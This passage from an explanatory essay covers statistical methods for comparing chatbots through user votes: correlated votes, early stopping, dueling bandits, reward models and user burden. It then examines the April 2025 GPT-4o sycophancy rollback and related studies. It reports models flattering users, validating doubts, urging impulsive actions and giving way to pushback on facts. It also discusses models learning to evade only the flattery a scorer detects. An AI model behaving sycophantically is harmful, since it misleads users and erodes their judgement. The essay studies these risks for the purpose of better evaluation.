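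*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) instead adjusts how often users see each possible output, to estimate the difference between two systems as precisely as possible. In simulations, its best design cut the squared error of a standard A/B test by 81% to 88%, so it could reach the same accuracy with between a fifth and an eighth of the traffic. Chatbots rarely write exactly the same answer twice, so it is unclear how much of this saving would remain for them. Still, a company may need fewer than the 1.24 million answers in the example.

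### Repeated votes from the same person

All the formulas so far treat each vote as independent. Ten votes from one person contain less information than ten votes from different people, because someone who likes one model's style will tend to keep choosing it. If everyone votes *m* times, the votes are worth:

votes / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between two votes by the same person. It is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if the person always picks the same model. Suppose 490 people vote ten times each and *r* is 0.1. Their 4,900 votes carry as much information as 4,900 / 1.9 ≈ 2,580 independent votes, so the company would need about 4,900 × 1.9 ≈ 9,300 votes to detect a 52% win rate.

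Votes are worth even fewer independent ones when a few people cast many of them. Suppose 1,000 people vote once and ten people vote 100 times each, giving the company 2,000 votes. With unequal numbers, *m* becomes the average, over all votes, of how many votes the same person cast, which is 50.5 here. If *r* is still 0.1, the 2,000 votes are worth about 340 independent ones. The company would have learned more by using only the votes of the 1,000 people who voted once.

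It can keep them by calculating a win rate for each person and then averaging these, so that each person counts equally. The same data are then worth about 1,020 independent votes. Airbnb similarly counts each user once, for whichever ranker won more of that user's comparisons, and then compares the number of users on each side. This matters because one booking earns credit in every search where the listing appeared, so a single decision can produce several wins.

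The same problem arises when many people judge the same thing. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), annotators compared a model's imitations of 100 people with what those people had written, with about six annotators for each person. The researchers averaged the votes for each imitated person, then calculated the margin of error from those 100 averages, because 600 votes about 100 people are not a sample of 600 people. A chatbot company should do the same if it shows many users the same prompts. Averaging by person or prompt also slightly changes what is measured, since daily users no longer count more than people who use the product once.

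SlopBench limits the number of votes from each visitor, which is simpler but discards some data. A company collecting side-by-side choices can do this by not asking the same person too often.

Repeated ratings from the same user can hurt the A/B test in the earlier example much more than the side-by-side test. An A/B test usually gives each person one model throughout, and some people give many thumbs-ups while most give none. Suppose each user gets 20 answers and the correlation between one user's ratings is 0.1. The A/B test then needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many answers, or about 3.6 million instead of 1.24 million. In the side-by-side test, a user with 20 turns votes only 0.1 times on average, so repeated votes hardly matter. A person's general willingness to rate doesn't favour either model, because the same person sees both answers. The side-by-side test's advantage in turns therefore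 grows from a factor of 1.3 to about 3.7. Interleaving is efficient for the same reason, since differences between users cancel out, but the reduction in turns here is still far smaller than Airbnb's.

### Stopping a test early

The company will want to look at the votes as they arrive and stop once one model is clearly ahead. An ordinary significance test isn't reliable when used this way, because each look is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. If two models are equal and the company checks at ten evenly spaced points, there is about a 19% chance that at least one check will be significant at the 5% level.

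*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that the company can check after every vote. The test works like a series of bets, in which the company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a small part of it on model A before each vote. With a bet suited to a 52% win rate, a vote for A multiplies the stake by 1.04 and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.96. If the models are equal, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The company also bets a second stake on B in the same way. It stops when either stake reaches 40, so the total chance of a false winner between equal models is at most 5%.

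If A's true win rate is 52%, this takes about 4,600 votes on average when the bets are the right size. If it is 55%, the test takes about 740. An ordinary test planned for a 52% win rate would collect 4,900 votes either way, so early stopping saves the most when the difference is larger than the company expected. The company has to learn the right size of bet from earlier votes, which makes the test somewhat slower. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also choose prompts and pairs of models adaptively, which lets them rank several models with 7% to 22% of the full number of evaluations.

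If the models are equal, the stakes may never reach 40, so the company should set a maximum number of votes before it starts. It should also set a minimum duration, because a busy chatbot could collect 740 votes in an hour, all from people who use it at that time of day. Radlinski and Craswell ran each comparison from Tuesday to Friday so that differences between weekdays and weekends wouldn't affect the results.

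## Choosing which models and answers to compare

A company with ten candidate models has 45 possible pairs. Giving every pair the 4,900 votes needed to detect a 52% win rate would take 220,500 votes, most of them about models the company will never release. The company can collect far fewer by using early votes to choose which pairs to compare next.

### The dueling bandit problem

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, formulated this as a mathematical problem, using interleaving to compare two rankers. In each round, a learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. Each pair has a fixed win probability that the learner doesn't know. The name comes from an older problem in which a gambler chooses between slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and sees how much each play pays rather than only a winner.

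Because the rounds involve real users, the learner should avoid showing them bad options while it learns. Regret measures how far it falls short of showing only the best one:

regret in one round = (P(best beats first option) − 0.5) + (P(best beats second option) − 0.5)

Suppose the best model beats model B 60% of the time and model C 55% of the time. Showing B and C adds 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 to the regret, while showing the best model and C adds 0.05. Showing the best model twice adds no regret but gives the learner no new information. A good method explores enough to find the best model, and its average regret per round then falls towards zero.

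### Can the learner skip some comparisons?

If A beats B and B beats C, it is useful for the learner to be able to assume that A beats C. Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter version of this assumption, which requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 60% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that strong stochastic transitivity always holds under the Bradley-Terry formula and similar ones that give each option a single score.

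Search rankers seem to fit the assumption well. Chapelle and colleagues tested seven triplets of rankers in 2012, and all seven satisfied it.

The evidence for language models is less consistent. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined seven collections of preferences, four about language models and three about image or video generators, and found violations of the rule in all of them. In one of the image collections, A beat D 63% of the time and D beat C 52% of the time, but A beat C only 60% of the time. Three of the models even formed a cycle, in which B beat D, D beat C and C beat B.

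This conflicts with the search result less than it seems to, because one bad triplet makes a whole collection fail, and the eight models in that image collection form 56 triplets. The win rates in the circle were only 51% or 52%, which take thousands of votes to tell apart from 50%. Luck also easily produces apparent violations. If B and C are equally good, A's true win rate against both is the same, so about half the time its measured win rate will be lower against whichever of them lost more of their direct comparisons, which looks like a violation.

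Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether chance could explain departures from the Bradley-Terry formula, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena. Giving each model a single score left 4.2% of the variation between pairs unexplained. When Xing simulated votes that followed the formula exactly, the average was 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of simulations reached 4.2%. The departure is therefore probably real, but small. It doesn't prove that strong transitivity fails. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. A true figure of 65% would break the formula but still satisfy strong transitivity.

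Xing notes that mixing votes from different prompts and people can create circular rankings. Suppose prompts are split equally between code, essays and translations. Users rank three models A, B, C on code; B, C, A on essays; and C, A, B on translations. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of prompts. Every user's ranking is sensible, but no model is best overall. A company in this position might do better to use a different model for each kind of task.

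Nothing this extreme happened in Gharat and colleagues' data. In each of the seven collections, one model beat all the others, which is enough for a company that only wants to find the best model.

### Narrowing down a handful of models

Elimination methods start with every candidate and drop one as soon as the votes show, with enough confidence, that it loses to another. If one model beats all the rest, the method eliminates it only if chance skews the votes, even when the weaker models beat one another in a circle. In the image collection, A lost to no other model, while B, C and D each lost to at least one. The method carries over from rankers to language models because users only have to make a choice.

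Showing that a weak model loses to one other model is enough to rule it out, and the most efficient opponent for this isn't always the best model. Gharat and colleagues give an example with three models. Model 1 beats model 2 63% of the time and model 3 65% of the time, and model 2 beats model 3 60% of the time. If all three cost the same to run, the most efficient plan compares model 1 with each of the others. If model 1 costs four times as much, 63% of the comparisons in the most efficient plan are between models 2 and 3, and the rest are between models 1 and 2. Model 3 loses less decisively to model 2 than to model 1, but demonstrating that loss costs less because it doesn't require running model 1.

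With real models and prices, taking cost into account saved only 2.4% to 5.9%. Choosing pairs adaptively mattered much more. In simulations based on four of the collections, a simpler method that rejected models in rounds cost 3.4 and 4.7 times as much as adaptive selection on two of them and more than ten times as much on the other two. These simulations allowed only a one in ten billion chance of error, so the ratios could be quite different at the 5% chance that most companies would use.

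A company may want a full ranking rather than just a winner, for example to choose a cheap model that is nearly as good as the best. The method from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, which ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the available votes, works like this:

1. A sorting algorithm asks for the winner between two models. Quicksort, for example, compares every model with one chosen model, splits them into a better and a worse group, and repeats this within each group.
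2. A language model reads the available prompts and predicts which ones will separate the two models most clearly. The method picks those prompts more often.
3. People vote on the two models' answers until the betting test described earlier declares a winner.
4. The sorting algorithm uses the result to decide which pair it needs next. If it needs the same pair again, it reuses the old result.

Sorting saves votes because it assumes that results are mostly transitive. Ranking 46 models with merge sort, another standard algorithm, takes at most 276 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 1,035. The method also allows a higher risk of error on nearly tied pairs, since they need the most votes to decide and getting their order wrong matters least.

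Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by replaying stored preferences. The LMArena and PPE datasets contain votes by people, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. Agreement in the table is the average share of preferences that match the ranking's order, so a random order would score about 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Votes used by quicksort | Agreement | Agreement using all votes |
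|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On LMArena, the method kept about 87% of the improvement over a random order while using less than a tenth of the votes. It needed the smallest share of the votes on UltraFeedback, where the preferences were closest to a consistent ranking from best to worst. The two sets of human votes contained many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking could agree with the majority on every pair.

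Allowing the same risk of error on every pair raised the share of votes to 15.0%, 29.7% and 11.5%, so most of the saving came from the other steps. Choosing prompts helped only a little. When tested separately, it reached a verdict with fewer votes than random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials.

That step would also be harder in a live product, because users write their own prompts. The company can only choose which conversations get a second answer, and must then reweight the votes so that each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its share of all conversations.

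### Learning a ranker's weights from wins and losses

Elimination needs a list of candidates. A ranker that adds up hundreds of weighted features has endless possible versions, so Yue and Joachims proposed searching through them with dueling bandit gradient descent:

1. **Perturb.** Make a copy of the current ranker and change all its weights slightly in a random direction.
2. **Compare.** Interleave the two rankers' results for the next query and see which one wins.
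3. **Step.** If the copy wins, move the current weights a smaller distance in the same direction. If it loses, leave them alone.

Many of these steps are mistakes, because a worse ranker often wins a single query. But helpful changes win slightly more often than harmful ones, so the weights improve on average. On artificial problems with 50 weights, the algorithm did about as well as one that was given the exact win probability in every round. Yue and Joachims also tested the algorithm on Microsoft search data with 367 features, using simulated users.

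They proved that, after enough rounds, the expected total regret is at most

constant × √d × T^(3/4)

where *d* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of comparisons. The constant depends on how far the weights can move and how sharply the win probability responds to them. Dividing by *T* gives an average regret of at most constant × √d / T^(1/4) per comparison. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. Keeping it the same with ten times as many weights takes 100 times as many.

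Going from 367 weights to a billion, which is small for a language model, would multiply the number of comparisons needed by about seven trillion. This figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithm might need far fewer comparisons in practice. But the calculation shows why random changes can't steer a language model directly.

Suppose the best small change to the weights would produce a model that beats the current one 55% of the time. A random change of the same size mostly points in useless directions, so its typical effect on the win rate is smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of weights. With 367 weights, a helpful random change would win about 50.26% of the time, and confirming the improvement would take about 288,000 votes. With a billion weights, it would win about 50.00016% of the time and take 784 billion votes to confirm. The algorithm doesn't confirm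 each change, but it still has to average out the same noise.

Search researchers eventually found a better approach too. *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) reports that every method introduced over a decade for learning rankings from live users extended dueling bandit gradient descent. A newer algorithm then used clicks to infer which documents users preferred and adjusted the ranking model's weights to rank those documents higher. It ended up with better rankings in early simulations. It learns more from each click because it uses the user's choice of document, while the older algorithm learns only whether a random change to the weights won a comparison.

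### How a reward model reuses each vote

A reward model has the same advantage. When a user prefers one answer, training changes the reward model in a direction that depends on how the two answers differ. For a simple reward model that adds up weighted features, the update is:

change in weights = step size × (1 − predicted chance that the winner would win) × (winner's features − loser's features)

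Suppose all the weights start at zero and a user asks how to sort a list in Python. Only one of the two answers includes code that runs, and they are otherwise alike. The model gives each a 50% chance of being picked, and the user picks the one with working code. With a step size of 1, the weight for working code rises to 0.5. If someone else later asks how to resize an image, the model will give an answer with working code a 62% chance of beating one without it, even though nobody has voted on that prompt.

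Real reward models usually start from a trained language model rather than a neat list of features. The language model already represents similar answers in similar ways, so a vote on one prompt also changes the scores of related answers to other prompts. The reward model can then score millions of new answers for the chatbot's training without more votes. Each vote still carries at most one bit, but the votes are only needed to train the reward model on what people like, not to train the chatbot to write.

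A reward model can generalize a wrong lesson just as easily. If the user preferred the first Python answer for its friendly tone, the model may still learn to score similar code higher. More votes on well-chosen pairs can distinguish between the two explanations.

### Asking about answers the reward model is unsure of

A chatbot can write ten answers to a single prompt, which gives 45 possible pairs. The most useful pair to show is one where the vote would change the reward model's predictions for other answers.

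A prediction near 50% isn't enough to identify such a pair. The reward model may predict 50% because it has good evidence that the answers are equally good, or because it has no idea. To tell these apart, a company can train several reward models on different samples of the votes and see whether they disagree. The expected information from a vote is the uncertainty of their average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their separate predictions. With four reward models and uncertainty measured in bits, this gives:

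| Chance of A winning, according to each reward model | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 60%, 60%, 40%, 40% | 50% | 0.03 bits |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

The first three pairs have the same average prediction, but a vote on the third gives about 18 times as much information as a vote on the second. If A wins the vote on the third pair, the two reward models that favoured it become nine times as credible as the other two.

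One method that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested used a cruder rule, favouring prompts where the predicted result was close to 50%. It needed fewer votes than random prompts in only 12% of trials on LMArena, 38% on PPE and 17% on UltraFeedback. Their goal was to find the better of two models, and a near tie gives little evidence of which is better. This result is a good reason not to favour prompts with close predicted results, but it doesn't test selection by disagreement between reward models, which has a different purpose.

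Xing raises a problem that affects both approaches. Users may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one has a serious mistake that few people notice. In Xing's model, each comparison has an attention level that multiplies the true difference in quality. When attention is low, the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about 100 times as many votes. A system that selects uncertain pairs could keep collecting nearly random votes on a pair with a hidden mistake.

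Collecting more votes is a poor way to fix this. Making the difference easier to see would work better, for example by highlighting where the two answers contradict each other or by running both pieces of code. Simulated raters can hide the problem, because a program that picks the better answer with a fixed reliability is as likely to miss an easy mistake as a hard one. A company testing a selection method should therefore have real users vote on equal numbers of pairs chosen by the method and pairs chosen at random, train a reward model on each set, and check which model better predicts votes on new, randomly chosen pairs.

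### What the comparisons cost users

Search engines can compare many rankers with little effort from users. In multileaving, an extension of interleaving, several rankers take turns adding results to one list, and a single click can provide evidence about many pairs of rankers. *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2017) proposes a rule called considerateness to protect users. Under this rule, the merged list never places a result above the highest position any ranker gave it. For example, if all the rankers agree on the top three results, the user sees those three at the top.

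A chatbot comparing five models this way would have to show five full answers. Even showing two adds reading time. If half of users vote, collecting 4,900 votes requires showing 9,800 pairs. If everyone reads both answers and each is 400 words long, the second answer takes 100 seconds to read per pair, or 272 hours in total. Halving the number of votes by choosing more informative pairs would save 136 hours, unless those pairs take longer to judge.

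The user may also have to read a worse answer, which they can ignore only if they recognise it as worse. Regret measures this harm only by how many people would prefer the best model's answer. Suppose the current model is the best. Rejecting a new model that wins 40% of the time takes about 196 votes, and its answers add 196 × 0.10 ≈ 20 to the regret. Rejecting one that wins 48% of the time takes about 4,900 votes and adds 98. The slightly worse model therefore adds about five times as much regret, yet 196 bad answers could easily do more harm than 4,900 slightly dull ones.

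Thompson sampling is one way to limit this drawback when choosing answers. The company picks two of its reward models at random and takes the answer each one scores highest. If the answers differ, the user sees both and votes; otherwise, the user sees only the one answer. Users never see an answer that none of the reward models ranks first, although this also hides any good answer that all of them undervalue.

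This resembles the considerateness rule, since every answer shown is ranked highest by some reward model. But it protects users less, because a reward model can be badly wrong about the unusual answers that cause disagreement. For questions about medicine or money, the company can show users its usual answer and send the uncertain pair to paid experts.

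## Checking that the preferred model serves users better

The model that wins the most votes isn't always the one that helps people most. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job may prefer an encouraging answer, return every evening to discuss the plan, and a year later regret quitting. The company would have a record of the vote and the frequent use, but not of the regret. To find out whether a model is good for people, a company has to distinguish three things: which answer users choose immediately, how much they use the product (engagement), and how well it meets their needs, as they would judge on reflection (satisfaction).

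### When worse search results increase use

Clicks can overstate or understate how satisfied users are. A user may click a link that looks useful and find a disappointing page, while someone who finds the boiling point of ethanol on the results page may leave satisfied without clicking.

Engagement can be even more misleading. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were more relevant than the results around them. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so a team that judged experiments by those measures would have released the bug.

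To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The company decides how many users are in each group of an A/B test, so the number of users can't show which system is better. Queries per session should fall if people find things faster, but they also fall when people give up. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often.

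Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22. If the user then gets fed up and has only 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 17.6. A short test may end before the number of sessions falls.

Interleaving would probably have caught the bug at once, because users would have seen good and bad results on the same page and clicked the good ones. In search, a direct comparison can correct a misleading engagement figure. Chatbot makers can't rely on this, because a direct comparison of models, like an engagement figure, can favour the worse one.

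### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI tested models at the time. The company ran fixed tests of skills such as maths and coding, checked for safety problems, and had experts chat with the model. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns.

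The new version did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. The company chose to rely on the test results over the experts' impressions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI believes the problem was caused by a combination of training changes that had each looked good separately. One of these was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

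*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account of the decision. This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the A/B test had preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH praised users too much and did too much to keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

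In its account, OpenAI mentions neither the return rate nor the channel, and says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a much clearer warning than a feeling that something was off.

The return rate matters because it is close to the measure that Kohavi and colleagues recommended for search. People mostly return to a search engine because it found what they wanted last time. They may return to a chatbot for that reason, or because it is pleasant and praises their ideas. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published after the rollback, that it cares less about time spent and clicks than about whether people did what they came for. It still tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign of usefulness. Tracking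 returns is reasonable, since people abandon useless products, but the return rate doesn't show whether users were right to prefer a flattering model.

Very heavy use can be a warning sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. These are correlations, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Still, a company that ranked models by the number of messages would count such conversations in a model's favor.

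### Why a more sensitive test would have failed sooner

Collecting more votes can't correct for users choosing an answer that they would reject on reflection. If a model wins votes by flattering users, more votes only make its lead clearer, whereas chance might have hidden that lead in a small sample.

Suppose that 48% of users would prefer the new model on reflection, but flattery adds six points to its immediate win rate, making it 54%. The company declares a winner if the result is significant at the 5% level. These are the chances that it will pick the new model:

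| Votes | Chance of declaring the new model better |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 4,900 | More than 99.9% |

If users prefer the model that flatters them, a method as sensitive as interleaving would lead a chatbot company to the wrong verdict after fewer conversations, and the company might release that model sooner. Choosing pairs adaptively has the same drawback, because the algorithm would quickly eliminate the models that flatter less. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't have supplied them.

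### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

The evidence since the rollback suggests that people like affirmation more than criticism, but don't always want more of it than ordinary chatbots provide.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions. People who got the affirming model rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

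In that experiment, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The other two experiments give better evidence of harm, because participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Reading an affirming answer made them 21% to 28% less willing to make amends.

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval, so their results don't show whether people prefer flattery to a neutral answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged their views. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose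 it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, in which those with a chatbot used it every other day to discuss personal matters. The sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and felt better after them. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so someone should repeat the study. If the result holds, a company could collect excellent ratings for every conversation and miss the harm, because those ratings wouldn't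 cover the rest of the user's life.

Two other studies found no preference for extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. For some decisions, people first talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to make them feel confident in their initial view. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable. There was also weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again, as measured by a choice that could affect which chatbot they got later.

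The ordinary chatbot in this study was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. But it brought people with opposite inclinations closer together than they were without a chatbot, and it made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. This is good evidence that a somewhat sycophantic chatbot can be better than none. The experiment didn't include a less sycophantic chatbot, so it doesn't show whether one would be better still.

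In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both how people rated a model and how good their emails were after its feedback. About 400 people used one of four versions of the same model, either to debate policy or to get feedback on their emails. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two versions instructed to flatter no higher than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups, although with roughly 50 people per group, the study could have missed small differences.

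These findings are fairly consistent with each other if ordinary chatbots already affirm people about as much as most people want. In that case, a vote is most likely to mislead when one model disagrees with users more often than the other. This is a problem for a company trying to fix sycophancy, because its better model may lose the vote.

### What OpenAI changed in its launch tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

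OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes part of such a check. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI also scored a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. This second measurement fills a gap in the April tests because it checks what the model did in live conversations as well as whether users liked it. But the comparison is with GPT-4o, which was already known for flattery, so a large improvement doesn't prove that the remaining level is harmless.

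OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer recognises. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement in the short term but warns that people may stop noticing it. A company that trains on one sycophancy test should therefore use a different one to decide whether to release a model.

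Other companies had such tests earlier, including Anthropic, which developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They also describe continuing pressure at OpenAI to increase use. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) recommends that business customers measure the work AI completes instead of the number of active users, which is closer to measuring whether the product helped.

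### Testing the vote with worse models

A company can test the vote like any other signal, using models it has deliberately made worse. Search researchers did something similar by damaging arXiv's ranker, and *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* explains why Bing should sometimes run experiments that briefly make its service worse.

For a chatbot, the company could make several altered copies of its current model:

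- one that agrees with users whenever they push back;
- one that adds a factual mistake near the end of long answers;
- one that ends every answer with a question to keep the conversation going;
- one that cites irrelevant sources, since voters have rewarded such citations before.

Each copy should differ from the original in only one way. If the agreeable copy wins or ties, the vote can't detect that fault, and the company needs another test for any update that might make the model more agreeable.

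Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version was only 8.7% accurate on factual questions when a simulated user kept challenging its answers, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Yet participants gave both versions similar ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction. They were discussing opinions or emails, so many may never have seen the problem. A validation test should therefore include tasks where the fault is likely to matter.

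Paid testers who know that some of the models are faulty are better suited than ordinary users to tests that include a model the company has made worse on purpose. They shouldn't bring real medical or personal crises to these tests.

### Asking again later and checking the result

The next check is whether people stand by their choices. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers and 550 choose the new model's. A week later, the company shows them the same pair, and 20% of those who chose the new model (110 people) change their minds, compared with 8% of those who chose the old one (36 people). The new model's win rate falls from 55% to 47.6%, so releasing it based on the first vote would probably have been a mistake.

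Not everyone will answer the second time, so the company should compare the two votes only among people who gave both. It should also choose the delay to suit the task. A day may be enough to find out whether some code works, while advice about a job could take months to judge.

A delayed vote can still be wrong if the answer changed how the person sees the situation. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who got affirming answers became more convinced that they were right, and they may still feel that way a month later. The company therefore also needs results that don't depend on the user's opinion. It can run the code, check a tax calculation, or have experts look for advice that could do harm, without telling them which model wrote which answer. If the user wanted help with a customer complaint, it can ask whether they got the refund.

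If later evidence usually matches the first vote for a type of task, the company can rely on quick votes for that type and repeat the slow check occasionally. Collecting more quick votes wastes effort if the two often differ.

### Keeping some users on an older model

A series of small changes can do harm that no single launch test detects. Suppose a model agrees with 10% of false claims, and each update adds two percentage points. With 1,000 test questions per model, the difference between 10% and 12% isn't statistically significant. After ten updates, the model agrees with 30% of false claims, even though each update passed a comparison with the previous model.

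Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. The rollback restored a version from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's chief executive had called that version too sycophantic as well. Comparing HH with it could show only how the two differed, not the flattery they shared.

A company can retest a saved copy of an old model at any time, but it can only measure the model's effects on people if some of them have kept using it. It could leave a random 1% of users on an older version for six months and survey them along with a random sample of everyone else. The questions should cover whether the chatbot's help worked, as well as things outside the product, such as sleep and friendships. The company should also count people who stop using the chatbot, because those who stay are likely to be the ones who like it most.

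Such surveys don't need millions of people. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at 5% significance and 80% power, each group needs about:

15.7 / d² people

Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction of 0.2 standard deviations, which takes about 390 people per group to detect. An effect a quarter as large takes about 6,300 per group. Running the test longer doesn't always make up for having too few people. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the margin of error didn't shrink as an experiment went on.

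The people on the older model miss out on improvements, so the company should give them urgent safety fixes, let them switch if they ask, and end the comparison early if one group is clearly worse off.

### Setting limits that no win rate can override

It is safer to set separate limits for accuracy and safety, and use the win rate only to choose among the models that meet them. If a company instead combined these measures with votes in one weighted score, enough votes could make up for almost any fault in a model. Kohavi and colleagues recommend something similar for revenue, which they would increase only if sessions per user don't fall.

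Each limit should allow for random error. Suppose a model may agree with at most 10% of false claims. A model that agrees with 90 of 1,000 has a measured rate of 9%, but the margin of error is 1.8 points, so the true rate could be as high as 10.8% and the model shouldn't pass yet. A model that agrees with 80 would pass, because the top of its range is 9.7%. The company should write down these limits before it sees the votes, since it is tempting to relax a limit for a model that users love.

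Rare harms need their own limits because an ordinary A/B test will miss them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about seven people in a test group of 10,000. If a new model doubled that to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers can test the model's behaviour directly with prompts that imitate conversations with these users, without waiting for someone to get hurt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

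Some problems won't have a limit yet, as sycophancy didn't in April 2025. If several experienced testers say that a model feels wrong, the company should delay the release for a few days and turn their worry into a test. For example, it could write 200 prompts proposing bad business ideas and count how often the old and new models praise them. The delay gives the company time to check whether the testers are right. They shouldn't have a permanent veto, because they will sometimes just dislike a change.

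### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

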